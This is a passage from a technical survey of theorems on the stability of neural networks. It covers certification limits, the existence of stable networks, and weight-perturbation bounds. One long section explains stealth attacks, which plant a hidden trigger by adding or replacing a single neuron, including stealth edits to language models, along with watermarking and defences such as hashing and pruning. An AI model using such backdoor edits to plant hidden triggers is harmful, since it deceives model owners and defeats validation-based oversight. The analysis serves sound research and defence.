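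At equal β, the two networks have weights of the same size, but the unstable one has smaller biases. A penalty that includes the biases therefore slightly favours the unstable network.

The Lipschitz bound on the distance to the boundary, which is the score gap divided by the slope, also fails. The gap is zero at the corners for both networks, so the bound gives no certificate for either, although one is stable up to 0.079.

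Pruning, which removes weights or neurons that seem unnecessary, does not select between the stable and unstable networks either. The two networks have nonzero weights in the same places, so a rule based on which weights are present cannot distinguish them. Removing one of the 2n neurons removes a face of the cube, and the network then misclassifies label-0 points that lie beyond only that face.

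A test with perturbed inputs can distinguish the two networks. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy* suggests adversarial training, which includes altered copies of the data in training, but warns that checking every point in a ball around each example may take too much computation in high dimension. Proving stability may require such a check, but a single random perturbation of each example would be enough to reveal this particular instability on half of the data.

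### A certificate covers only the data at hand

The stable network is stable only for some data distributions. If all the label-1 points move outward to the corners of that network's larger cube, it still makes no errors but becomes unstable in the same way as the first network.

It is harder to notice the problem when only some of the points move. Suppose k of the 2ⁿ corners move outward. An example drawn from this distribution is one of the moved corners with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, so M independent examples contain none of them with probability

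(1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)ᴹ.

In that case the owner can certify the network on every example in a sample and still encounter an unstable input later. For n = 50, moving about 23 billion of the 10¹⁵ corners makes 1 in 100,000 examples unstable. A sample of 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing none of the unstable ones.

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* concludes that the owner needs to certify a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. Ruling out a single moved corner, which has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, does require that many, but bounding the overall failure rate requires far fewer. If 10,000 fresh, independent examples all receive certificates, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence, for any n, that fewer than 0.03% of future examples from the same distribution would not receive one. Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on the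 use, and the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes.

### When the data outgrow the network

In the cube example, a stable network exists within the given architecture. By contrast, an earlier theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, describes classification problems that any ReLU network of fixed size can solve only unstably, while a larger network solves them stably. They published the full proofs in a journal version in 2025.

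The correct label in their problems depends only on the first coordinate of the input, x₁, which lies between 0 and 1. The labels alternate in stripes that narrow towards x₁ = 0. Stripe k covers x₁ from a/(k + 1) to a/k, where a is a constant between ½ and 1, and its label is 1 if k is even and 0 if k is odd. The distribution puts one data point in each stripe. The point's second coordinate is a small number δ if the label is 1, and zero if the label is 0.

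So the second coordinate alone is enough to classify every data point correctly. A network can ignore the stripes and output x₂/δ, which takes only one active neuron per layer. But shifting x₂ by δ changes the network's answer without changing the true label, which depends only on x₁. The proof sets δ to half the allowed perturbation size (in Euclidean length), so the shift can be arbitrarily small.

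A network that avoids this shortcut has to learn the stripes, and a network of fixed size can learn only a limited number of them. Along a straight line, a ReLU network with N₁, N₂, … neurons in its hidden layers is made up of at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… linear pieces. Because each piece is linear, the thresholded output switches at most once per piece. A network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons has at most 11 pieces, so it must misclassify at least one of 33 points with alternating labels on the line. Shifting the second coordinate of the label-1 points to zero is a tiny change that puts all the points on such a line. The network must therefore be wrong either at a data point or after a tiny change to one.

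The theorem makes this precise for random samples. For a failure probability p and a number q of points, it requires at least

C · max( p⁻³, [q (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2) )

training and validation examples together. With probability above 1 − p, a network of this size then fits all of them perfectly. But every network of this size, however trained, gives a wrong answer after the same small change to at least q of the examples. The change affects at most two coordinates. The power 3/2 arises because wide stripes are far more probable than narrow ones, so the number of different stripes in a sample grows only as the sample size to the power 2/3.

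The stable network depends only on x₁ and uses four neurons for each stripe with label 1, so it has to grow with the sample. Bastounis and colleagues therefore conclude that variable dimensions are necessary for stability. They also conclude that there is "no remedy within the standard DL framework", even with adversarial training, because standard methods fix the architecture before training.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The conditions in the proof make C about four million. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, q = 1 and p = 0.1, the theorem needs about four billion examples to guarantee one failure. For two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, it needs about 4 × 10¹⁵. The bound is loose, since 303 alternating points on the line would be enough to make the 100-neuron network fail. But someone with a fixed data set can choose a larger network, and the theorem then gives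 no result until the data set is large enough for that network too.

For a fixed network, q grows only as the sample size to the power 2/3, so the share of the data guaranteed to fail also shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. In the cube example, that share stays near one half.

The larger network's output does not depend on the second coordinate, so no shift by δ can affect it. But it is guaranteed to be stable against changes in every coordinate only up to a distance of (C·m/p)⁻⁴, where m is the larger of the numbers of training and validation examples. In the four-billion example, this distance is at most about 10⁻⁶⁸. The narrowest stripes in a large sample are extremely thin, and no classifier that follows them can be stable across their edges.

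### Networks that exist but that no algorithm computes

There is always a network whose training error is within a set tolerance of the smallest the architecture allows. Bastounis and colleagues use the same stripes to prove that no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can find such a network with a guaranteed probability above one half.

To "compute" such a network here, an algorithm only has to report the network's outputs on the training points to within about a quarter. It need not supply the weights. The algorithm never receives the training points exactly, but it can request each coordinate to any number of binary digits. It must stop after a finite number of requests and must work for every valid sequence of approximations.

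The difficulty is deciding whether δ is zero or just very small. If δ is positive, a network can compute the labels from the second coordinate, and the correct outputs are close to the labels. If δ is zero, all the points lie on one line, and with at least 3(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… points, every network of the given size has an error of at least ½ on some label. The correct outputs in the two cases are too far apart for any single answer to be accurate enough for both.

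An algorithm that has read 100 digits of δ, all of them zero, cannot distinguish δ = 0 from a tiny positive δ. Reading more digits doesn't solve this, because an even smaller positive δ would also have zeros in all of those places. Suppose the algorithm's output is suited to δ = 0 with probability u and to a tiny positive δ with probability v. Since u + v is at most 1, at least one of u and v is at most ½. Every algorithm therefore has a training set on which its probability of success is essentially no better than ½.

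The result of Bastounis and colleagues holds even when the algorithm has help that no real computer has, such as a device that supplies the best network for every approximate version of the data. The argument therefore does not depend on training getting stuck in a poor solution.

The result has little to do with instability either, or with classifying the training data. An algorithm that prints the known labels succeeds whenever δ is positive. It fails at δ = 0 only because no network of that size could produce those labels. The result also depends on treating the stored data as approximations to unknown exact numbers. Bastounis and colleagues defend this by pointing out that computers round even a number like 1/3. But a training program normally takes the stored numbers as the data, so it can check whether δ is zero and, if not, easily write down the network that outputs x₂/δ. That network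 needs a combined weight of 1/δ, so a cap on the size of the weights would rule it out for very small δ.

### Stable networks for any classification problem

Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, ask instead how much stability networks can achieve when their size is unlimited. They first need a measure of stability for the correct classification. The Lipschitz constant does not work because a classification jumps between labels at its boundary, so its slope is infinite wherever the boundary lies.

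Their measure, class stability, adds up the distance to the boundary over the whole input region:

S(f) = ∫ h(x) dx,

where h(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Take inputs between −1 and 1. For a classifier that switches label at zero, h(x) is |x| and S is 1. If the labels at the two points −0.5 and 0.5 are also reversed, S falls to 0.375 (Liu and Hansen print 0.5). If the rational numbers have one label and the irrational numbers the other on each side of zero, S is 0, since every input has a differently labelled one arbitrarily close by. A second version of the measure ignores exceptions of zero volume, so the two reversed points no longer count.

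The first of the two theorems is that, for any distance t > 0 and any closed, bounded input region, some network correctly labels every input in the region that is farther than t from the boundary between classes. The network can have either a single hidden layer with as many neurons as needed or many layers with at most n + c + 2 neurons each, where n is the input dimension and c is the number of classes.

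The proof assigns each class a score equal to h(x) if x belongs to that class and zero otherwise. These scores are continuous, so by the universal approximation theorem, some network matches them to within t/2. At any input farther than t from the boundary, the network then scores the correct class above t/2 and every other class below t/2.

This also guarantees stability. If a point lies more than 5t from the boundary, all inputs within 4t of it have the same label and lie more than t from the boundary. The network classifies all of these inputs correctly, so it is 4t-stable at the point.

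The second theorem applies to every classification whose regions have a volume, and uses the version of class stability that ignores exceptions of zero volume. A network with one hidden layer can match the classification on any finite list of inputs that, ignoring such exceptions, have a positive distance to the boundary. The same network can err only on a region of arbitrarily small volume and have a class stability at least as high as the classification's, or lower by an arbitrarily small amount. Class stability is a total over the region, so individual inputs may still lie close to the boundary.

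Neither theorem conflicts with the stripe example. When a = 1, only 21 stripes are wider than 0.002, so a fixed network that classifies those 21 correctly is right at every input more than 0.001 from a boundary. About 77% of the data are that far from a boundary if the data points are placed near the middle of their stripes. The instability that Bastounis and colleagues prove concerns the infinitely many thinner stripes.

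The theorems put no limit on the size of the network and give no method for training it. Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can find the networks whose existence they prove. They also note that if the input region is unbounded, the network may have to change with the input.

### Corners and flat boundaries

The cube theorem is consistent with the theorems in which random noise is almost harmless, mainly because those theorems cover only inputs at a positive distance from the boundary. The cube's label-1 points lie on the boundary, at corners where n flat faces meet, so nearly every random step from one of them crosses at least one face.

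Moving the data inside the cube by a distance a from each face restores the protection, but a corner tolerates less noise than a single face. Each coordinate of the noise is close to Gaussian, so the chance that a noisy point stays behind n faces is about the n-th power of the chance that it stays behind one. In 3,072 dimensions, this gives the following chances that noise changes the answer.

| Length of the noise | One flat face | Corner where 3,072 faces meet |
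|---|---|---|
| 10a | 0.0000014% | 0.004% |
| 15a | 0.011% | 29% |
| 20a | 0.28% | 99.98% |
| Any length, data on the boundary (a = 0) | 50% | nearly 100% |

Noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary is therefore harmless at both the flat face and the corner, but noise twenty times as long is harmless only at the flat face. This difference shows why the results for flat boundaries extend to several classes only if few boundaries meet near the input.

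### From constructed distributions to natural data

The cube distribution puts half of its probability on a finite set of points. This set has zero volume, so the distribution violates the density conditions of the theorems on random noise for any choice of constant. Photographs seem unlikely to follow this distribution, since even a little camera noise would spread the points around each corner.

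The unstable network is also unusual among the error-free ones. Any cube with faces between 1/√n and (1 + ε)/√n classifies all the data correctly, and only the smallest has the data on its boundary. The theorem proves that training error does not distinguish these networks, but not that training selects the least stable one. Von Berg and colleagues list as an open question whether the usual training methods favour classifiers with a larger average distance to the boundary.

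Trained image networks have not shown the cube network's instability in experiments. If they had it, almost any random change, however small, would alter nearly half of their answers. But when Fawzi and colleagues tested trained classifiers, random changes had to be many times longer than adversarial ones to have an effect.

The theorem shows that zero training and test error alone do not imply that a network is stable, since the cube distribution is a counterexample. Proving stability from zero error also requires an assumption about the data or a test on altered inputs.

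Natural data can contain a more plausible version of the shortcut in the stripe example. Images of one class may share a faint mark, for instance from the camera that took them, and a network can reach high accuracy by relying on it. Bastounis and colleagues attribute instability to features like this, which match the labels well but change easily. Their stronger claim, that no fixed architecture can be both accurate and stable, requires labels that alternate without end along a line. It is unknown whether the labels for a natural class such as "cat" alternate this way, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do.

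Von Berg and colleagues prove a link between size and stability under a more natural assumption, called isoperimetry. It requires any function that varies slowly from input to input to be nearly constant over most of the data, as happens for Gaussian data or data spread evenly over a sphere. They measure stability as the average distance to the boundary over the data distribution, where Liu and Hansen integrate over the whole input region. Suppose some labels are wrong or unpredictable, so that even the best available classifier makes errors, and a network fits its M training examples clearly better than that. If the network comes from a finite family that p parameters describe, with p at least M, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order

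√( p / (M n) )

for inputs of length about 1 in a high dimension n. With one parameter per example this is of order 1/√n. Keeping the distance at a fixed size requires about Mn parameters.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Mn is about 154 million, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. If the images vary in only 50 independent directions, it falls to 2.5 million. For networks with continuously variable weights, the theorem instead limits the average score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant, a ratio that is never larger than the average distance. Having enough parameters is necessary in these results, but von Berg and colleagues do not prove that it is sufficient.

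Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training data. The average distance to the boundary and the test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off. They estimated each distance by increasing the size of an attack until the network's answer changed, so the true distances may be shorter. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy.

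Liu and Hansen's estimates for handwritten digits show a less regular relation. They trained four networks with test accuracies between 95.5% and 98.8% and averaged the size of the smallest successful perturbation over the data. With projected gradient descent, a standard attack, the average was 4.1 for the networks with 102,000 and 11 million parameters and 17.3 for one with 134 million. These averages depend heavily on the attack, ranging from 13.7 to 56 for the largest network.

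## Theorems on changing a single neuron

Most of the theorems so far fix the network and change its input. A stealth attack instead changes the network to alter its output on one chosen input, called the trigger. Tyukin and colleagues stated the problem precisely in 2020.

The owner has a secret validation set of at most M inputs and a record of the network's output on each. The attacker can edit the network but has never seen this set. The edit is a successful stealth attack if it changes each output on the validation set by at most a tolerance ε and changes the output on the trigger by a required amount Δ. In a classifier, this output is the score of one class, so a large enough Δ changes the predicted class. The definition doesn't depend on whether any of the predictions are correct.

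The theorems concern an attacker who doesn't know the validation set and adds only one neuron. The task would be easy for an attacker who knew the set and could change many weights, because retraining a large network can change its output on one more input while preserving all its outputs on the validation set.

### Why one neuron is enough

The added neuron takes its input from an intermediate layer, where every network input corresponds to a point in an n-dimensional latent space. Suppose the points for all the validation inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The neuron's weights form a vector in the direction from the centre of the ball to the trigger's point, so its weighted sum measures how far a point lies in that direction.

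Suppose a trigger lies at distance 1 from the centre and no validation point extends beyond 0.9 in its direction. A ReLU neuron with its threshold at 0.95 outputs exactly zero on the whole validation set, so the tolerance ε can be zero. If its output rises by 1,000 per unit of distance past the threshold, it adds 50 to the chosen class's score at the trigger. A sigmoid neuron, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, never reaches zero exactly. For its contribution to the score to stay below 0.001 on the validation set and still reach 50 at the trigger, its weighted total must rise by at least 216 per unit of distance. Tyukin and colleagues note that such smooth neurons may need large Lipschitz constants.

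The plane at 0.95 cuts off 0.7% of a two-dimensional disc, but less than 1 part in 10¹⁰¹ of a 200-dimensional ball. A validation point is also unlikely to have a component as large as 0.9 in a random direction, since that is about 13 times the typical size, 1/√n with n = 200. Stochastic separation theorems formalize this by showing that, in high dimension, a plane almost always separates one random point from a very large set of others.

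### The 2020 bound

Tyukin and colleagues draw the trigger's point x′ uniformly from the unit ball. A number g between 0 and 1 sets how much room the neuron has. The attack can fail only if some validation point v extends too far towards the trigger, which means x′·v ≥ g|x′|². Completing the square turns this condition into

|x′ − v/(2g)| ≤ |v|/(2g).

The triggers that v spoils therefore all lie in a ball of radius at most 1/(2g), which has at most a share (1/(2g))ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. M validation points spoil at most M times that share, so

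probability of success ≥ 1 − M(1/(2g))ⁿ.

For a validation set of a million inputs and g = 0.9, the bound is −6.8 at n = 20, which is no guarantee, and 0.98 at n = 30. At n = 200, the chance of failure is below 1 in 10⁴⁵.

Unlike the theorems on random noise, this theorem assumes nothing about how the validation data are distributed within the ball. Only the trigger is random, so the owner may choose the validation inputs in any way that doesn't depend on it.

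As g approaches 1, the bound approaches 1 − M/2ⁿ. Tyukin and colleagues conclude that such attacks are hard to spot without a validation set of about 2ⁿ inputs, which is about a billion at n = 30. The attacker's guarantee disappears at that size, but if the validation images cluster in one part of the ball, there may still be none near the trigger.

### Success in any dimension

A year later, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, showed that a low dimension does not rule out a high probability of success. The trigger of 2020 could fall anywhere in the ball, including near the centre, where validation points may surround it. The new trigger lies at a chosen distance from the centre, a share r of the ball's radius. At r = 1 it sits on the surface of a ball that contains every validation point, and a plane just inside the surface can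 cut off as little of the ball as the attacker likes. (If the trigger lies outside the ball, a plane can separate it from the whole ball, and the attack always succeeds.)

If some input has exactly the chosen latent point, the probability of success is at least

1 − M · k · (1 − g²r²)^((n−1)/2) / (g r),

where k is about 0.4/√n. For a million validation inputs, g = 0.9, r = 1 and n = 20, this is 98.6%, where the 2020 bound gave nothing. In five dimensions a guarantee of 98% needs g = 0.99984. The neuron must then be about 600 times steeper than at g = 0.9, because it has to add the same amount to the score over a much shorter distance.

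The theorem assumes that the attacker knows M and the radius of some ball, not necessarily the smallest, that contains the validation set's latent points. In the journal version, *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023) point out that this radius can be derived from the network itself, for example when its weights are known and pixel values have a fixed range. They also no longer require the attacker to know M, because M affects the guarantee but not the construction of the neuron.

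The other assumption is that the chosen latent points are reachable, meaning that for each one, some actual input produces a latent point close to it. A ReLU layer never outputs negative values and often outputs many zeros, so much of its latent space is unreachable. Tyukin and colleagues therefore consider only the directions in which the latent point can move around a given input, and n is then the number of those directions. The guarantee depends heavily on how closely the trigger matches its chosen point. In the five-dimensional example, a 1% mismatch makes the bound useless again.

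Their second theorem gives the same bound for a trigger close to a particular target image. The neuron measures distances from the target's latent point instead of from the centre of the ball. It does not activate on the target, so the change remains hidden even if the owner's validation set includes the target.

The third theorem treats the validation data as random, with a cap C on how densely they can cluster in latent space. Under this assumption, the main risk is that the trigger happens to point towards the centre of the data. The proof counts this risk only once, instead of adding up a chance of failure for each of the M validation points, as it does without the assumption. Tyukin and colleagues call this effect concentrational collapse. They calculated the following guarantees for n = 200, M = 2,500, g = 0.9, r = 1/3 and C = 100. The miss is the distance between the trigger's latent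 point and the chosen point, as a share of the trigger's intended distance from the target.

| Miss | Guarantee for any validation data | Guarantee for random validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 15% |
| 10% | none | 89% |
| 5% | 11% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 96% | 99.9% |

The third theorem also covers triggers that differ from the target in only a few latent directions. With five directions out of 200 and otherwise the same values, the guarantee is between 33% and 67% for misses from 30% down to 1%. The first two theorems guarantee nothing in that case.

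### Experiments on two image sets

Tyukin and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their CIFAR-10 network was a residual network, in which a block's input can bypass the block's layers, and it had a test accuracy of 87.56%. The validation set had 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,475 for MNIST. An attempt with an added neuron succeeded only if the neuron's output was exactly zero on every validation image, so a successful attempt could not change validation accuracy.

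| Data | Latent directions used | Trigger distance r | Neuron added | Neuron replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 9 on average | 1/2 | 13 of 20 | no count given |
| Digits | 109 to 128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Digits | 32 to 39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Digits | 30 to 39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

In the seven CIFAR-10 failures, the neuron responded to some validation images. The tolerance was zero, so any response counted as a failure, although a small one may not change an image's class. With only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 41% to 85%. The layer feeding the neuron has 128 values, but only about nine are nonzero for a typical image, so the attack had far fewer directions to work with than the layer's width suggests.

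In the tests on digits, using fewer directions halved the success rate, and moving the trigger twice as far from its target restored it. The theorems predict this fall and rise, but not the success rates themselves. With all available directions, the misses in the digit experiments ranged from 18% to 44%. For the miss in the first attempt, the first theorem allows a failure probability of 0.156 per validation image, so it guarantees nothing for more than six images. Even with no miss, it would allow 0.00049 per image, which for 2,475 images adds up to more than 1. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for validation points on the surface of the ball and assumes that every miss brings the trigger closer to them.

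The theorems cover adding a neuron. Replacing an existing neuron also removes whatever the old one did, so this version of the attack requires a neuron that the network can do without. In the CIFAR-10 network, Tyukin and colleagues could remove any one of 85 of the 128 neurons in the layer without changing an answer on the validation set. Removing one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the answers. They also trained 100 digit-classification networks at each of several layer widths and removed the most dispensable neurons. Validation answers stayed the same in over 90% of cases with 400 neurons in the layer and in over 60% with 10. Tyukin and colleagues give no conditions that guarantee a network has a dispensable neuron.

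A trigger can also fool the original network, as an ordinary adversarial example does. Six of the 20 digit triggers did so. The original network gave the other 14 the same label as their targets, so only the edit could change those labels. The CIFAR-10 triggers looked almost identical to their targets, while the digit triggers were visibly different.

### Repairing an error with the same neuron

The geometry behind the attack can also be used to correct mistakes. If a network mislabels a particular photograph, adding a neuron that responds only to that photograph can raise the score of the right class without changing the network's other answers. The proof of the 2020 bound uses a proposition from the 2018 work on error correction by Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues.

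An attacker can draw the trigger at random and place it at the edge of the data, but a repairer has to correct the error wherever it lies, so a guarantee for repairs needs an assumption about the data. If the data fill a 200-dimensional ball evenly and g = 0.9, a neuron that corrects an error at 0.9 of the radius also responds to fewer than 1 in 10⁴⁶ other inputs. For an error at 0.3 of the radius, the same estimate gives an upper limit of about 1 in 4,000. A service that handles many inputs could therefore wrongly change many answers while correcting one error.

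### Edits to language models

In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models, which respond to a text called a prompt. Their edits change the response to one prompt, either by replacing one neuron in an existing part of the network or by inserting a small block with one new neuron for each edit. Language models routinely rescale their latent points to lie on a sphere or a stretched sphere, so a plane can isolate a small cap around the prompt's latent point.

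The guarantee depends on a measure of how easily random points separate from each other. For two independent points x and y from a distribution D, and a threshold t, Sutton and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as

n(D, t) = −1 − log₂ P( (x − y)·y ≥ t ).

The intrinsic dimension is higher when x is less likely to extend as far as y in the direction of y. For points spread evenly in a d-dimensional unit ball, n(D, 0) is exactly d. If all points coincide, n(D, t) is −1 for any negative t.

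A short argument turns this measure into a guarantee. Suppose the edit responds to any prompt whose latent point lies in a cap around the edited prompt's point p, where x·p ≥ 1 − θ on a unit sphere. Let q be the probability that a random prompt falls in this cap. Two independent prompts both do so with probability q². In that case the angle between them is at most twice the cap's angular radius, which implies (x − y)·y ≥ −2θ(2 − θ). The probability of such a pair is 2^(−(1+n)), where n is the intrinsic dimension at that threshold, so

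q ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2).

If the test prompts have an intrinsic dimension of 20, wrong activations are limited to about 1 prompt in 1,450. A dimension of 40 limits them to about 1 in 1.5 million. Sutton and colleagues prove the same bound for a fixed test prompt and a randomly chosen trigger, using the triggers' intrinsic dimension instead of the test prompts'. This version applies when an owner fixes the tests before an unpredictable trigger appears.

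The intrinsic dimension can be measured, so the guarantee doesn't require an assumption about density. Sutton and colleagues estimated it at different depths of each network from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. Even if none of these pairs meets the condition, the probability that a pair meets it could still be around 1 in 200 million, so a sample of this size can't support a bound on q much below 1 in 14,000.

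Sutton and colleagues tested the edits on three language models: Llama 3 8b, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4b. They took factual prompts from two datasets, treated every response that differed from the dataset's as an error, and made 1,000 single corrections per dataset. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the dataset activated the edited neuron. Early layers had lower intrinsic dimension, and edits there were less selective and more often failed to produce the wanted response. Replacing a neuron in a later layer slightly changed other responses, mostly because the original neuron had been removed. The inserted block avoids that loss. Sutton and colleagues used it to make up to 4,000 corrections at once with very few wrong activations, except in Mamba's early layers, where edits often activated one another.

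Earlier repair methods use a similar principle. Transformer-Patcher adds neurons for individual mistakes, usually in the last layer, while GRACE compares each input's latent point with a stored list of corrections. Sutton and colleagues found that edits worked best about halfway through the network, where the intrinsic dimension was highest. They showed that their measure also applies to GRACE.

A selective neuron corrects the network's response to only a few inputs. In their attack experiments, Sutton and colleagues used misspelled prompts as triggers and found that other misspellings of the same prompt rarely activated the neuron. This helps an attacker avoid detection, but it also suggests that after an edit corrects the response to one prompt, a slightly different wording may still get the old, wrong response. Sutton and colleagues conclude that networks that are easier to edit are also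 more vulnerable to stealth attacks.

### Marking a network

The same kind of neuron can identify a stolen copy of a network (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*). The owner draws the neuron's weights at random and then searches for an image that activates it strongly. The owner keeps the image secret and can later test whether a suspected copy responds to it.

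They inserted such neurons into several layers of four widely used image networks, with 40 or 50 random draws per layer. In the tests, no ordinary image activated a neuron more strongly than that neuron's trigger did. One of their theorems bounds the chance that a random neuron responds to a random input, using only the mean and total variance of the latent points. For a fixed mean and total variance, this bound shrinks roughly as 1/n. The exponential bounds for stealth attacks shrink much faster, but this one requires no cap on density.

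Adding the mark requires no retraining, so anyone with access to the weights can do it. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could therefore add a second mark and claim ownership, so an owner needs evidence of who added a mark first.

### Defences

Checking file integrity is the most direct defence. Tyukin and colleagues suggest computing a hash, a short code that depends on the whole network, and comparing it with the hash of the trusted original. With a secure hash function, even a one-neuron edit almost certainly changes the hash, whatever the trigger. The method cannot detect an edit made before the owner computed the first hash. A downloaded network may already contain such an edit, and its published hash will match if the attacker supplied both. The owner also needs to protect the reference hash and know who may legitimately change the network.

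Tyukin and colleagues also recommend removing redundant neurons. This leaves an attacker no neuron to replace unnoticed, but the attacker could still add one. Even the digit networks with 10 neurons in the layer usually had a redundant one.

Pruning after an attack may work better. An owner can remove a neuron that never responds to any validation image without reducing validation accuracy. This would remove the ReLU neuron used in a successful attack with zero tolerance. But Sutton and colleagues describe marks that share a neuron with one of the network's normal functions, and pruning idle neurons doesn't remove those.

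Another recommendation is to use narrower layers, which reduce the number of latent directions. In the digit experiments, attack success fell to 10 of 20 with fewer directions, but moving the trigger farther away cancelled the benefit. The 2021 theorem also guarantees high success in any dimension if the attacker can match the chosen latent point closely enough. Narrow layers also made the digit networks more fragile, with larger losses when removing a neuron did affect them.

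Tyukin and colleagues also propose making triggers harder to compute, for example by obscuring the gradients that guide the search. They cite evidence that this doesn't always stop an attacker. Someone who can edit the network can often also work on a private copy with the defense removed.

### What a validation set can establish

A validation set can bound how often an edit affects ordinary inputs. Suppose that after the edit, the owner draws 2,475 independent inputs from the network's normal use, and all outputs match the record. The owner can then conclude with 95% confidence that the edit changes the output for fewer than about 0.12% of such inputs. A stealth attack can easily stay below this limit because it needs to affect only one input, which the attacker can submit deliberately.

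Sutton and colleagues give a bound of this kind for a known, fixed neuron. If none of 10,000 sampled inputs activates it, their formula limits its activation rate to about 2%. They present this limit as guaranteed, but no formula can guarantee it for every possible sample, since a neuron that activates on 5% of inputs has a tiny chance of staying inactive on all 10,000. The 95% confidence limit of 0.03%, applied earlier to 10,000 certified examples, is sounder and tighter.

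More validation data lowers these limits in proportion to 1/M, but never to zero. The comparison also requires outputs recorded before the network was edited. Outputs recorded afterwards already include the edit's effects and will match perfectly, even on the trigger.

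## Bounds and verification for changes in the weights

A bound on weight changes covers every change up to a stated size, including random faults and rounding, while comparing a network's outputs before and after a change tests only that change. The bound usually applies to only one input at a time. It is exact for the last layer of a network.

### The last layer

The last layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix with one row per class. Suppose class A wins and leads the runner-up B by a score gap m. If D is a change to the matrix, with rows D_A and D_B for these two classes, the gap changes by

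D_A·x − D_B·x.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this amount is at most (‖D_A‖ + ‖D_B‖)‖x‖. The sum in brackets is at most √2 times the Euclidean size of D, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Any change that removes the gap therefore satisfies

‖D‖ ≥ m / (√2 ‖x‖).

Subtracting m/(2‖x‖²) times x from A's row and adding the same vector to B's row closes the gap with a change of exactly this size. The other classes score more than m below A, so making any of them tie with A takes a larger change.

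For m = 4 and ‖x‖ = 20, the smallest change has size 0.14. It lowers A's score by 2 and raises B's by 2. If x consists of 512 equal numbers, each of the 1,024 weights in the two rows changes by 0.0044. Closing the gap between the scores with a single weight would require changing it by about 4.5.

A random change of the same size does much less. This comparison is simple arithmetic, not a published result. With 10 classes and 512 inputs, the layer has 5,120 weights, and a random change has a component of about 1/√5120 of its size along the most harmful direction. It typically moves the gap by m/√5120, or 0.056, which is about 70 times too little to close it. Random and adversarial input changes differ by the same factor of √n, except that n is the number of pixels instead of the number of weights.

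Independent noise with standard deviation s on every weight typically moves the gap by √2·s·‖x‖, regardless of how many weights the layer has. At s = 0.07 the typical change is about 2, so the noise has a 2.3% chance of closing a gap of 4.

These figures concern the answer at one fixed input. A weight change can also make the network less stable to input changes without altering any of its answers on the data, as the nearly identical cube networks show.

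### Earlier layers

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives a formula for the smallest change in any single layer's weights that turns the network's present scores into a specified set of new scores. The calculation first finds the change d in the layer's output that makes the later layers produce the new scores. If the layer's input is x, the smallest weight change that produces d has size ‖d‖/‖x‖. For the last layer, moving both leading scores to their midpoint requires ‖d‖ = m/√2, so the smallest weight change has size m/(√2‖x‖), which matches the earlier result.

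In an earlier layer, moving both scores to their midpoint may not be the tie that needs the smallest weight change. The two-input network from the first section has middle values of 3 and 1 at the input (2, 1), and scores of 3 for A and 2 for B. Moving both scores to 2.5 requires middle values of 2.5 and 1.25, which means a change of size 0.25 in the first layer's weights. Middle values of 2.8 and 1.4 also produce a tie, at 2.8, with a change of size 0.20. The formula is exact for specified scores, but finding the smallest change that alters the answer also requires a search over the possible ties.

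The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that a small change in the scores corresponds to one specific change in the layer's output. A ReLU that outputs zero breaks this assumption because it blocks small changes, and pooling breaks it by merging neighbouring values into one. Evans and Tanner can still choose a change in the layer's output that gives the desired scores, but the result is then only an upper limit on the smallest weight change.

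The same formula covers edits that must preserve the scores on other inputs, as a stealth attack must on the validation set. In the last layer, where x is the vector entering the layer, such an edit can use only the component of x orthogonal to the other inputs' vectors. If that component is a third as long as x, the edit has to be three times as large. If the layer has 512 inputs and the edit must preserve the scores for 512 linearly independent vectors, the component is zero, and no edit to that layer's weights can change the score on x while leaving the others exactly unchanged. An added ReLU neuron avoids this limit because it can output zero on all the other inputs.

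### Changes in several layers

For changes spread over several layers, Evans and Tanner have no closed formula. They use a Lipschitz constant instead, this time for the scores as a function of the weights at a fixed input. If this constant is L, any weight change that alters the answer has Euclidean size at least

m / (√2 L).

In the last layer, L is ‖x‖ and the bound is exact. For the first layer of the small network, the bound is 0.16, while the true minimum is 0.20.

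Allowing more layers to change often lowers the minimum and can never raise it, since the extra layers can stay as they are. In the small network, the smallest change is 0.20 in the first layer alone and 0.22 in the last layer alone, but about 0.15 in total when both change.

L is difficult to find because sensitivity to one weight can depend on the others. If a signal x passes through two weights a and b in turn, the output is abx, and its sensitivity to a grows with the size of b, so no single L holds for all possible weights. A rigorous bound needs an L that holds throughout a region around the trained weights, and it certifies only changes that stay inside that region. The derivative at the trained weights is much easier to compute, but it only estimates the effect of a change and does not guarantee a bound.

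### How close the formulas came in experiments

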